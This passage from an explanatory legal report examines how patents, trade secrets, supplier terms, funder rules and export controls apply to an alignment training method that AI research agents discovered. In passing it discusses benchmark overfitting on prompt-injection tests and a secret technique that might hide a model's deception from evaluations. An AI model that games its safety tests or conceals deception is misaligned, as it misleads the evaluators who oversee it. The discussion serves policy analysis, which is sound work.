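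PatentVest read all 69 of OpenAI's patent families, each a group of filings on one invention, and found none on RLHF or model architecture. OpenAI filed 49 of them itself, mostly on products such as ChatGPT's editing tools and agents that operate a computer. Anthropic had about 17 families but originally filed only one of them, on its computer-use agent. PatentVest thinks the companies patent what competitors can see and copy, and rely on secrecy or publication for the rest. This fits with how hard it would be to prove that a rival had used a training method.

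OpenAI does have some patents related to alignment. PatentVest's own list includes a content-moderation model, a tool that removes personal information from text, and a check that blocks dangerous actions by a computer-use agent. These are safety tools, but they mostly work alongside the main model rather than training it to behave well. The list is also incomplete, because applications filed from roughly early 2025 onwards were not yet public in July 2026.

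Other companies and universities have filed on variations of the published methods:

| Applicant | Subject | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Training several models, averaging their parameters and repeating | IPQwery |
| DeepMind | Training a generative model on several reward objectives at once | IPQwery |
| Google | Reward models that use retrieved reference material | PatSnap |
| Palo Alto Networks | A second language model that scores hallucinations, with the scores used as rewards | PatSnap |
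| Royal Bank of Canada | Rewards for trading agents based on comparative performance | PatSnap |
| Alipay; Zhejiang University | Preference optimisation without a separate reward model | PatSnap |
| Baichuan; Peking University | RLHF training pipelines | PatSnap |

The DeepMind entries come from a database listing, IPQwery's *DeepMind Technologies Limited*. It marks both as "in force", but they are international applications, which give no right to stop anyone until a national or regional office grants a patent. PatSnap's *RLHF for AI Agents* (2025) counts at least eight filings by the Royal Bank of Canada, more than by any other applicant in its sample. Most of these have little to do with AI safety. PatSnap describes the Alipay and Zhejiang filings on a page about preference optimisation and covers Baichuan and Peking University in a comparison of training methods.

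The USPTO has granted at least one patent that sounds close to constitutional training. Patent Leaderboard's *Systems and methods for aligning large multimodal models* (2024) lists a patent from October 2024 on aligning language models with "domain-specific principles". We can't tell from the title how much the patent covers, because a rival infringes only by doing everything in one of its claims. But the grant shows that the USPTO will issue patents in this area.

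The leading laboratories have so far brought few lawsuits over such patents. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) noted that OpenAI had paid for fast examination and obtained some patents within nine or ten months, and suggested that it might want to enforce them or use them as bargaining chips. Two years later, PatentVest found no patent lawsuit started by OpenAI and no programme to earn money from licences. It warned that this could change if OpenAI went public, because shareholders might expect it to use its patents.

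### What do patent pledges promise?

A patent pledge is a public promise by a patent holder not to enforce some or all of its patents, or to enforce them only in defence. In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI pledges to "only use our patents defensively", as long as the other party does not threaten or assert a claim against OpenAI, start a proceeding against it, help anyone else do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

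These conditions give OpenAI a lot of discretion. The pledge doesn't require the claim to be about patents, so a newspaper that sued OpenAI over copyright might lose the pledge's protection. It also doesn't define harm, so OpenAI could argue that a competitor harms it by taking its customers. MBHB's *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024), an analysis by a patent law firm, concludes that the exceptions make the statement much less of a promise than it appears. Crouch (2024), a patent law scholar, compares it to Elon Musk's 2014 announcement that Tesla was opening up its patents, which also left many questions unanswered. He suspects that OpenAI's pledge may turn out to be mostly public relations.

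It is also uncertain whether anyone could enforce the pledge. In Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge*, Ghosh, who directs the school's intellectual property institute, doubts that the statement has clear legal backing and says OpenAI could still enforce its copyrights, trade secrets and contracts. *OpenAI’s patent pledge*, a journal article, compares the wording with the pledge in Moderna v Pfizer/BioNTech, where the UK High Court became the first court to analyse whether such promises bind the company that makes them. The article identifies possible withdrawal as one of the main open issues. In the United States, a company could argue that it would be unfair to let a patent owner go back on a pledge the company had relied on, but it would have to prove that reliance.

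Google's best-known pledge, from 2013, is more precise and much narrower. Google promised not to sue users, distributors or developers of free and open-source software over patents that it listed by number, unless they attacked Google first. The pledge would not cover a rival's private training program even if Google held and listed a patent on the method.

Anthropic has only one patent family of its own to pledge. If it patented the deception method and adopted OpenAI's wording, another laboratory could train its models with the method but would risk losing protection if it had a legal dispute with Anthropic. A safer pledge would list the patents, limit the exceptions to patent lawsuits, and bind later buyers of the patents. The last condition matters because patents in this industry often change hands, and most of Anthropic's came from other companies.

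## Can a company keep the technique secret?

Anthropic published the deception method, so the method can no longer be a trade secret. If the company had kept it confidential, trade secret law would have been easier to use than patent law, because trade secrets don't require proof that a person conceived the method. But the law allows others to discover a trade secret independently, and research agents make that quick and cheap.

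### Protection without a human creator

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act and the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model law that nearly every state has adopted, both require that the information be valuable because it is secret and that its owner make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Neither requirement depends on who or what produced the information. Campanelli (2024), in *Can ChatGPT Keep a Secret?*, calls trade secrecy the most viable protection for AI-generated inventions, because the owner of a trade secret need not be a natural person.

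Sprankling, in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, explains why the law differs here from patents and copyright. Congress passed the patent and copyright statutes under a constitutional clause about "authors and inventors", but it based the federal trade secret statute on its power over interstate commerce, and the states passed their own trade secret laws. Sprankling also thinks a human-creator rule would be unworkable. No office registers trade secrets, so no official would check where one came from, and a company could credit an employee with a machine's idea. His strongest argument is that a trade secret leaves everyone else free to discover the same information, so protecting a machine's discovery restricts the public less than a patent would. False credit is less of a worry for agents like Anthropic's, whose logs record what they wrote.

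The value test is easy to pass. Sprankling quotes a standard legal reference work that requires only an advantage that is "more than trivial". Failed experiments can count too. The official comments on the uniform act, which WIPO publishes, give the example of expensive research proving that a process will not work. Chen and colleagues produced findings of this kind. On sycophancy, agents that could use only supervised fine-tuning (training a model to reproduce example answers) closed at most 6% of the safety gap, whatever data they used. Agents free to use any training method closed 26%. A rival that knew this could skip that line of research.

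According to the same comments, reasonable efforts include telling employees that a secret exists, limiting access to those who need it and controlling entry to the premises. A company does not have to take extreme or very expensive precautions. For research agents, reasonable efforts would mean restricting who can read the shared forum, the code and the mini-papers, and getting confidentiality agreements from outside contributors. Leaks through web searches are easy to overlook. Anthropic's agents searched the web before each proposal, and a detailed query can reveal an idea to the search company. A laboratory could give its agents a prepared literature review instead.

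### Who owns a secret that an agent found?

The definition of "owner" in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* is circular because it does not explain how title first arises. The uniform act does not define the term.

Sprankling decides who should own a secret discovered by an AI system by asking who can make use of it. He rules out the system itself because it cannot license a secret, guard it or sue over it. If a company owns the system and only its own staff use it, he would give the secret to the company, much as an employer owns the copyright in its employees' work. When a supplier offers its system to the public, Sprankling would give the secret to the user unless a contract says otherwise, because the supplier usually doesn't know the secret exists and the user is better placed to use it. He would consider joint ownership only where the supplier contributed significantly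 more than access to the system.

Sarah Tishler of Beck Reed Riden summarises Sprankling as favouring the AI system's owner, but that is true only when the company using the system also owns it. A rule favouring owners and a rule favouring users would both give Anthropic the secret, because it owned and used its agents. Only the rule favouring users would give the secret to a small laboratory that rents Claude to do its research.

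The owner of a trade secret may not know what it is. In *Can AI systems create trade secrets that no human is aware of?* (Brookings, 2024), law professor John Villasenor imagines that a company's AI system has identified a promising drug formula, but nobody at the company has read it yet. If the formula were not already a trade secret, an insider could copy it and sell it to a competitor without breaking trade secret law. Villasenor thinks this would defy common sense, and the statutes do not require the owner to know the information.

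To sue over a secret, though, a company must describe it precisely enough for a court to separate it from general knowledge in the field. Tishler cites a Texas case in which the judge rejected descriptions such as "machine learning" and "proprietary software". Anthropic's agents proposed 1,601 methods, probably more than any employee has read closely. On Villasenor's reasoning, the company could have owned secrets in methods that nobody had read. The harness's mini-papers would also have given it a ready description of each method, which other AI-generated secrets would lack.

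None of this has the authority of a court decision. Hrdy (2025), in *Trade Secrets and Artificial Intelligence*, lists the protection of AI output among the major issues commentators still debate. Sprankling knew of no lawsuit over the theft of an AI-generated secret.

### Secrets developed in a chatbot

A company can also lose a secret by telling it to its AI supplier. Rebecca Trinidad, who represented herself, lost this way in Trinidad v. OpenAI, a January 2026 case about material developed in ChatGPT. She alleged that OpenAI had turned her methods into products. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* relied on Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), a Supreme Court case about pesticide data. Under that case, an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses the property right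 in it.

Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms were an unfair, take-it-or-leave-it contract, so her consent to them did not count. The judge answered that she needed to have taken reasonable measures to protect the information and had alleged none, so it made no difference whether the terms bound her.

Soon afterwards, in United States v. Heppner, Judge Jed Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not cover about 31 documents recording a criminal defendant's conversations with Claude. One reason was that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' conversations and disclose them to others. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) concludes from the two cases that sharing confidential information with a public AI platform, without safeguards, is legally the same as making it public. The rulings don't go that far. Trinidad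 was suing the company she had confided in, and her complaint mentioned no precautions. A court might rule differently if a stranger had stolen the same notes.

Business accounts are safer because Anthropic promises in its commercial terms not to train on customers' data or disclose it. This resembles an ordinary confidentiality agreement with a consultant. According to IPWatchdog, such a licence supports a claim that the customer took reasonable measures to protect the secret, but is unlikely to be enough alone. A court would probably also look at who had access, what the customer's policies allowed and whether it trained its staff. Anthropic keeps some data to detect abuse, and an opponent could use that to argue that the protection was inadequate.

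Anthropic did not face this problem in its August study because it ran its own models. A lab that rented its agents would be in Trinidad's position if its researchers used personal accounts.

### How cheaply could a rival repeat the search?

According to the comments on the uniform act, several independent developers can each hold the same secret, and each may use it. Sprankling adds that any of them may generally publish it, which ends the secret for all of them.

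The August study shows roughly how much it would cost to repeat the search. Five agents worked for up to 48 hours at about $4 an hour each, so a full run costs at most 5 × 48 × $4 = $960. This excludes the agents that surveyed the literature, the monitors and the computing for training. Training about 150 methods for half an hour each would take 75 hours on one chip, which adds about $225 if a chip rents for $3 an hour. Testing the trained models could take as long again. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours, when the five had cost about $130.

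Larger models cost more, mainly because of the chips. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues ran 12 agents for a week on Qwen2.5-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters, and gave each agent eight chips.

| | One failure, small model | Ten failures, 72-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 5 | 12 |
| Time | 48 hours | 7 days |
| Cost of agents at $4 an hour | $960 | About $8,100 |
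| Chip time for training | About 75 hours | About 16,100 hours |
| Cost of chips at an assumed $3 an hour | About $225 | About $48,000 |

The larger search costs nearly 50 times as much, though it is still cheap for a leading AI company. The agents found their best solution about 80 hours before the end, so a rival that stopped then could have saved almost half the cost.

These figures are for one run, which might not find the same method. When Chen and colleagues repeated a search under the same conditions, the results varied by more than the differences they were trying to measure, so a rival might need several runs. Ten small runs would cost $9,600 in agent time, the same as 64 hours of a human researcher's time at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

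The rival also needs benchmarks and software to run the agents, and Anthropic has released both. If a company kept its benchmarks private, a rival would first have to build its own, which could take longer than the search.

A rival can also catch up by using a different method. In the audit for dishonesty, a middling method did as well as the winner, so the deception method could have lost most of its commercial value while legally remaining a secret.

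### Is the method "readily ascertainable"?

Information that others can readily find out by proper means is not a trade secret. If a $960 search counts as readily finding out the technique, its owner would have no trade secret claim even against someone who stole it. IPWatchdog found no reported decision on whether this rule applies to information that generative AI can retrieve or reconstruct.

The comments on the uniform act describe information as readily ascertainable if it is available in trade journals, reference books or other published materials. Sprankling reports that most courts look at the time, effort and expense a defendant would need to acquire or reproduce the information. He expects courts eventually to judge this by what AI systems can do. An AI system could assemble in minutes a customer list that once took hundreds of hours of phone calls, and another system given the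 same prompt could produce the same list. The owner would then have to show that other people's AI could not easily reproduce the information. Having used a private system or a very long, detailed prompt would help.

*What Is Ready Ascertainability?* (Graves, 2025) proposes a narrower definition. Information would be readily ascertainable if someone could easily collect it from more than one public source, and people in the field would recognise that those sources together disclose it. Graves, a trade secret lawyer, complains that courts mostly apply this requirement to customer lists and neglect it in disputes over complex technology. He would also keep ready ascertainability separate from independent discovery, and he sets a lower bar than patent law's obviousness test.

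The two approaches lead to different results for the deception method. The general idea of training a model to answer consistently under pressure had already been published, so nobody could have kept it secret. The use of matched true and false statements is harder to classify. Unless the published papers together disclose that step, Graves's definition would leave it protected, because a rival would have to find it by experiment rather than by reading. If cost matters instead, a step that a two-day search can find for under $1,000 looks readily ascertainable.

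The law's wording gives some support to the cost-based approach. The statutes refer to information that is readily ascertainable "by proper means", and the comments list independent invention as a proper means. But a court should ask how often ordinary agents arrive at the particular recipe, not whether they can find some method that works. If only one in 50 runs used matched true and false statements this way, a rival could not count on finding that recipe for $960.

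Protecting AI-generated inventions as trade secrets requires protecting the AI as well, according to the title of a post by trade secret lawyers Erik Weibust and Dean Pelletier that the law blog Written Description (2025) recommends. Anthropic sells access to Claude Opus 4.8, the model that found the deception method, so a rival could run the same search with the same agent. A laboratory would have a better claim to secrecy for a technique that only its unreleased models could find.

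Where the laboratory sues may also matter. California, home to both Anthropic and OpenAI, left the phrase "readily ascertainable" out of its version of the uniform act, and Graves finds the state's case law muddled. The federal statute requires that a trade secret not be readily ascertainable.

### When researchers change employers

A researcher who moves to a rival could explain the main idea of the deception method in one sentence. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction, distinguishes an employee's own skills and talents, which are not trade secrets, from facts learned on the job, which can be. Knowing how to build a balanced training set is a skill, but the fact that Anthropic's agents had succeeded with one particular pairing, while still secret, would be something learned on the job.

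Courts have been reluctant to treat hiring a rival's staff as trade secret theft. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports on a suit in which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to steal source code and other secrets. In a separate suit, xAI alleged that one of its former engineers had admitted taking secrets about Grok, its chatbot. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026, and dismissed it permanently in June. She held that asking a new employee about past work is not encouraging theft, because otherwise employers would risk liability whenever they asked candidates about their experience.

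Even with a stronger complaint, it would have been hard to prove that OpenAI used what the engineers knew. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* expects proof of use to be one of the hardest questions in such cases. Research agents' records could make it easier to settle. If a new employee wrote a former employer's idea into the agents' instructions, the records would show where the search began, and the result would not be an independent discovery. Records showing that the agents started from public papers and found the method without a hint would be good evidence for the defence, although a hint given in conversation might not be recorded.

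The penalty for stealing a method that is cheap to rediscover may be small. Under the U.S. Code, judges can't stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions they put on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows. Under the uniform act, an order against using a stolen secret should last only as long as the thief's head start over honest competitors, which could be very short if a rival's agents could have found the method in two days. Damages can include the thief's unjust gains, but the saved research costs might be only a few thousand dollars. For wilful and malicious theft, federal judges can add up to twice the damages and award legal fees.

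The federal statute applies more broadly outside the United States than a patent does. It covers theft abroad if the offender is a US citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if someone did something in the United States to further the theft. A US company that stole the method would therefore still be liable if it moved the training abroad, even though the move can avoid a US process patent.

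### Choosing between secrecy and a patent

Patenting a technique makes it public. Sprankling warns that if the patent office publishes an application and then refuses it, the applicant may end up with neither a patent nor a secret. The risk is high for methods that AI agents found, because nobody may qualify as the inventor. A company that files only in the United States can reduce the risk by asking the USPTO to delay publication.

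A company that keeps a method secret has only a limited time to patent it. In Celanese v. ITC (2024), Celanese had sold an artificial sweetener made with a secret process in the United States more than a year before it applied for a patent on the process. The Federal Circuit held that these sales barred the patent, even though buyers could not have learned the process from the product. The court rejected Celanese's argument that Congress changed this rule when it reformed patent law in 2011.

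If Anthropic trained a commercial Claude model with a secret method, the one-year period would probably start when it first sold access to that model. The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic's customers pay to use a model rather than take home a product, but the rule exists to stop inventors from profiting from a secret for years and then adding 20 years of patent protection, and that reason applies equally to AI services. Experiments on Gemma that Anthropic never sold would not start the period. European law is more lenient, since only what the public could have learned counts against a patent application.

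Secrecy also leaves a company exposed to other people's patents. One company's secret use of a method generally does not stop an independent inventor from patenting it, because the public learned nothing from that use. US law gives the earlier user a limited defence. The user must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it acted in good faith and used the method commercially in the United States for at least a year before the inventor filed a patent application or published the invention. Internal commercial use counts.

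The required year of prior use is a long time when agents find methods in days. Suppose a laboratory's agents find a method in March, and the laboratory starts training its commercial models with it in April. If a rival applies for a patent on the method in December, the laboratory has used it for only eight months and cannot rely on this defence. Dated logs would prove when it started, but it would still be four months short. The laboratory could still argue that the method was obvious or that the rival had no human inventor.

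A laboratory that qualifies can continue using the method, but it cannot license the defence to others. It can transfer the defence only by selling the business that uses the method, and the buyer may then use the method only at the sites where it was already in use. The patent still applies to everyone else.

### What regulators and evaluators may see

Transparency laws leave companies considerable room to keep methods confidential. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to publish a report when they release a new model. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The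 law does not require developers to publish their training recipes, so a company could report that it trains its models to resist pressure without explaining how.

Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), as Anthropic and OpenAI have, agree to give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Any summary they publish can leave out sensitive commercial information. A method shown to the AI Office should still count as secret, because the EU's AI Act requires officials to keep such information confidential. US law is similar. In the Monsanto case, the Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed data after promising by statute to keep it confidential.

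Outside evaluators may see more than the public does. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

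How much a redaction harms a report depends on what the company removes. Readers can judge a model's honesty without knowing the learning rate, but they need to know which tests the company's agents were optimising for. When Chen and colleagues had one team optimise for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On a second benchmark it closed only 2% of the gap, and on a third it made the model 12% worse. An evaluator who used the first benchmark without knowing that the team had optimised for it would think the model much safer than it was. Companies should therefore be able to redact a training recipe but not the list of tests they trained against.

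Employees can also take a secret to the authorities. Federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret to an official in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Sprankling considers this too narrow for AI, because a system can be dangerous even if no one has broken the law. He would protect anyone who confidentially tells a designated official about an AI secret that they reasonably believe poses a significant risk to public health or safety. In California, SB 53 partly closes this gap. It protects safety staff at frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the company has broken the law. A researcher might qualify for this protection if they had good reason to think that a secret technique was hiding dangerous deception from the company's tests instead of removing it.

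## Can an AI supplier, a funder or a government restrict the technique?

Anthropic built, owned and ran its own agents, so no supplier could restrict how it used the deception method. A university or small company would more likely rent an agent, perhaps with grant money, and would then have to follow the terms it agreed to with the supplier and any funder. A government can also restrict a technique without the owner's agreement.

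### Who owns what a rented agent finds?

The three main American suppliers leave the results to the customer, though their wording differs slightly. Under OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, a business customer owns all output, and OpenAI "hereby assigns" any interest it has. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, found the same assignment in the version dated January 2026. Anthropic's commercial terms, which ConductAtlas dates to June 2025 and recorded as unchanged in October 2026, contain a similar assignment that is "subject to" the customer's compliance with the terms. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) contain no assignment, only a promise that the company "won't claim ownership" of generated content.

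Anthropic's condition probably matters little. Read alone, it might mean that a customer that breaks the rules never receives the rights, but Anthropic also agrees, without that condition, that customers own their outputs, and it disclaims any rights to them.

The customer does not get exclusive use of the method. OpenAI warns that other users may receive similar output and says the first customer does not own those responses. Google reserves the right to generate the same content for others. If two universities use the same agent to work on the same failure, each could own its own copy of the deception method.

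The customer also bears most of the risk that an agent has reproduced a method someone else patented. Suppliers promise to defend customers against some intellectual property claims, but Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* exclude claims over "a patented invention contained in an Output", as did Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024). OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) cover output that infringes other people's rights, but not where the customer has combined the output with products that OpenAI didn't supply. A training recipe has to be applied to a model to be used, so this exception would usually apply unless the model was OpenAI's.

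### The ban on competing models

All three suppliers forbid customers from using their services to compete with them. An alignment technique is often a way of training models, so the wording of these bans matters. The Anthropic clause comes from the commercial terms as archived by ConductAtlas, and Anthropic has had a similar clause since at least May 2024.

| Supplier | What the customer may not do | Exceptions |
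|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services | Models that classify or organise data, if the customer keeps them in-house; fine-tuning OpenAI's models through its own service |
| Anthropic | Access the service to build a competing product, including to train competing AI models, or support anyone else's attempt to do so | Whatever Anthropic expressly approves |
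| Google | Use the service to develop models that compete with it | None in the Gemini terms |

The clauses are obviously aimed at distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. The deception method involves very little distillation, because most of its training targets are Gemma's own answers. The agent supplies an idea and a program. But the program is also output, so under OpenAI's wording anyone who trains a model with it is using output to develop a model. Whether that is allowed depends on whether the model competes, and none of the three clauses defines "competes".

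Suppose a university rents an agent, finds the deception method and tests it on Gemma-2-2B for a paper. Few people would choose that model over ChatGPT or Claude, so the university is probably safe under all three sets of terms. Releasing the trained weights is slightly riskier, since a company could build a product on them.

A start-up that sells a chatbot based on an open model is in a worse position. If it found the method with an OpenAI agent and used it to make its chatbot more honest, it would be developing a model that arguably competes with ChatGPT. If so, it would own the method but be unable to use it on its own product. Anthropic's clause leaves more room for argument, because it concerns why the customer accessed the service. A start-up could say that it had not accessed Claude to build a competitor if it rented Claude for general research on deception and only later applied the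 result to its chatbot, but not if it set the agent to work on the chatbot itself.

Other laboratories that read about the method are much freer to use it. OpenAI defines output as what its service returns for the customer's own input, so a rival that uses a published method is not using output, even if the rival is also an OpenAI customer. Anthropic forbids customers to support a third party's attempt to access Claude in order to build a competitor. Giving a rival a finished method seems to fall outside that ban, unless the customer ran the research on the rival's behalf. The start-up that found the method may therefore be the only company that cannot train a chatbot with it.

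An arbitrator might avoid this by reading the bans narrowly, because suppliers sell coding agents to companies that build AI products, and many of those customers would be in breach if all agent-written training code counted. But OpenAI wrote two specific exceptions and could have written a third for code and ideas. Its exception for classifiers suggests that it meant the ban to be broad. That exception also causes a problem for safety work. A monitor that flags deceptive answers is a classifier, so if a laboratory used OpenAI output to develop one that competed with an OpenAI product, it could run the monitor in-house but could not give or sell it to anyone else.

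Suppliers could solve most of this problem without giving up their protection against distillation. Anthropic's clause already lets the company approve competing uses, so it could announce a standing approval for alignment techniques that include none of Claude's answers as training data. OpenAI could add a similar exception. Suppliers would lose little, because rivals may use such techniques anyway once someone publishes them.

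Some other terms could catch an alignment researcher by surprise:

- **Safeguards.** OpenAI and Google forbid customers to bypass the safety measures on their services. A university could study jailbreaks on Gemma with a rented agent, but it would need the supplier's permission to attack the supplier's own model.
- **Preview models.** Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* limit customers to evaluation and testing, and forbid them to disclose generated output to third parties. Google exempts a list of models, including Gemini 3 Flash, when customers use them on its agent platform. A researcher who found a method with a preview model not on that list could not publish the agent's mini-paper without permission.
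- **Feedback.** If a customer tells OpenAI that a training method would make its models more honest, OpenAI may use that feedback without restriction or payment.

It is unclear whether the ban outlasts the contract. The May 2025 agreement's list of sections that remain in force after termination omits the section with the restrictions. A start-up could close its account and argue that it was then free to train with the method. OpenAI would probably answer that the start-up had accepted the limit when it generated the output.

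### Have suppliers enforced the ban?

Suppliers have enforced their terms by cutting off access, and the best-known cases concern copying or competition between laboratories. In August 2025, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's staff had broken its terms. OpenAI had been comparing Claude's responses with its own models', including on safety questions, and called this standard practice in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

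Neither case involved a method that a customer's agent had found, and neither ended in a court judgment on what "competing" means. In the first, Anthropic was willing to treat safety testing differently from other uses by a rival. A small laboratory couldn't rely on that, because Anthropic could refuse permission.

A supplier could also claim damages. OpenAI's agreement normally rules out claims for lost profits, but not when a customer breaks the restrictions. It also caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A university that misinterpreted the word "compete" would therefore risk roughly a year's fees, while a company that knowingly ignored the ban could owe much more. Disputes go to private arbitration, although either side may ask a court for an order to stop abuse of the service. A public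 ruling on how the ban applies to alignment techniques is therefore less likely.

For most customers, losing access is the bigger threat. If a supplier suspended an agent-run laboratory's account, the laboratory would have to move its research to another model, and the other big suppliers have similar bans.

### Agents that run on open-weight models

A laboratory can avoid these terms by running its agents on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The laboratory is then bound by a licence instead of a service contract, and no supplier can switch the agent off. Licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 don't restrict what users do with a model's output. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence in 2025 and expressly allowed others to distil it.

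Companies that write their own model licences sometimes restrict how the model's output can be used. Meta's licence for Llama 3 forbade using the model's output to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped that ban from Llama 3.1 onwards, but a developer who distributes a model trained on Llama's output must begin the new model's name with "Llama". Alibaba's licence for Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models in Anthropic's August study, calls for a notice such as "Built with Qwen" in the documentation of any distributed model that its output helped to improve. Read literally, this would apply to a chatbot trained with a recipe that a Qwen agent wrote.

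The licence of the model under study matters as well as the licence of the model running the agent. Google's terms for Gemma 2 cover modified copies, so anyone who distributes the more honest Gemma that the deception method produces has to pass on Google's use restrictions. Those restrictions don't extend to the method itself, because a laboratory that applies it to another model trains that model on its own answers rather than Gemma's.

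### OpenAI's idea of a share in discoveries

In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief raised the possibility that a supplier might want a share of what its customers discover. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) wrote that as AI moves into drug discovery, energy and finance, "licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created." The Information reported that at Davos she had given the example of OpenAI taking a licence to a drug found with its technology.

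Many readers took this to mean that OpenAI would claim part of its users' discoveries. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*, Kevin Weil of OpenAI replied that Friar had meant possible partnerships with large organisations. He said that OpenAI was not doing this yet, and that any deal would be a bespoke agreement that did not affect individual users. Sam Altman suggested in February that OpenAI might pay for a drug company's use of its models and "get some royalty" in return, but said that it had no such partnerships, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026).

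*Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work* (Albergotti, 2026) soon dismissed the plan to give biotech companies free software in exchange for royalties on any drugs they developed. OpenAI formed a partnership with the drug maker Novo Nordisk that April. BioPharm International (2026) describes the partnership as bringing AI into Novo Nordisk's work from early research to manufacturing. No royalty deal has become public since Altman spoke.

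OpenAI's standard terms assign its whole interest in the output to the customer, so it would need a new contract to claim a share of an alignment technique. A royalty would also bring in little, since a training method for honesty earns no sales of its own and rivals can find substitutes cheaply. A supplier might care more about a licence to use the technique on its own models. It would be better for safety if the supplier gave free access to its agents in exchange for a promise to publish, because every laboratory could then use the result.

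### What a funder can require

A funder's power to restrict a technique comes from the grant agreement, and public funders usually leave ownership with the researchers. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, normally lets the organisation that generates intellectual property own it and expects the organisation to use it. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds alignment research with public money and contributions from companies, including Anthropic. In a mixed fund like this, the spread of a technique would depend most on whether grantees have to publish and whether a contributing company sees the results before its rivals do.

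In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act lets universities and small businesses keep the inventions they make with federal money if the inventors have assigned them their rights, a condition at issue in Stanford's dispute with Roche. The grantee must report each invention to the agency that funded it and decide within two years whether to keep title. The government receives a free licence to use the invention or have others use it on its behalf. The agency may also "march in" and require the grantee to license others if, for example, the grantee isn't putting the invention to use or isn't meeting a health or safety need. No agency did so during the Act's first four decades. The safety ground could in principle cover an alignment technique that a university had licensed exclusively to one AI company.

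These rules may not apply to a method that no person conceived. The Act covers inventions that are or may be patentable, and a method without a human inventor cannot be patented in the United States. A university could then argue that it had no invention to report. Without a patent, the government would not need a licence to use the method, but it would have no march-in rights either, and the university might keep the method as a trade secret. Federal grant rules separately let the government obtain, publish and otherwise use the data produced under a grant, whether a person or an AI produced them. An agency that wanted a technique to spread could use that right to obtain and publish the AI agents' logs and training data.

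A grantee's promises to its funder can conflict with its promises to an AI supplier. If it agreed to publish its results and then found the technique with a Google preview model, it might have to break one contract to keep the other. The simplest precaution is to check the supplier's terms before choosing the agent.

### Secrecy orders on patent applications

Governments can restrict a technique on national security grounds even if they did not fund it. No government is known to have used a secrecy order or an export control to restrict an alignment method, although a secrecy order would probably not become public.

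Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies may inspect patent applications. If an agency concludes that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the USPTO orders the applicant to keep it secret and withholds the patent. Each order lasts up to a year, and the agency can have it renewed repeatedly. An applicant who discloses the invention anyway may lose any right to the patent, and wilful disclosure is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The applicant can ask for compensation. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, according to USPTO figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists.

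University researchers have received secrecy orders. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, was trying to patent an encryption device when the government ordered him to keep it secret. The university protested, and the government withdrew the order within months.

The Act works only through patent applications, so it does not affect a laboratory that never files one. An order also serves no purpose once the invention is public, and applicants can ask the USPTO to cancel it on that ground. The deception method would be an unlikely target. A test that draws out a model's knowledge of weapons would be a more likely one, because describing how to find that knowledge could help someone misuse it.

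A company that wants to patent a US-made invention abroad must first get a licence from the USPTO or wait six months after filing in the US. Otherwise it can lose its American patent. The rule depends on where people made the invention, and nobody has settled how it applies to an agent that runs on computers in several countries.

### Export controls

Export controls can restrict a technique even if nobody tries to patent it. The US Export Administration Regulations cover technical information as well as goods, and they treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But they do not apply to published information, including anything posted publicly on the internet. They also exclude fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as long as the researchers have accepted no restrictions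 on publication for proprietary or national security reasons.

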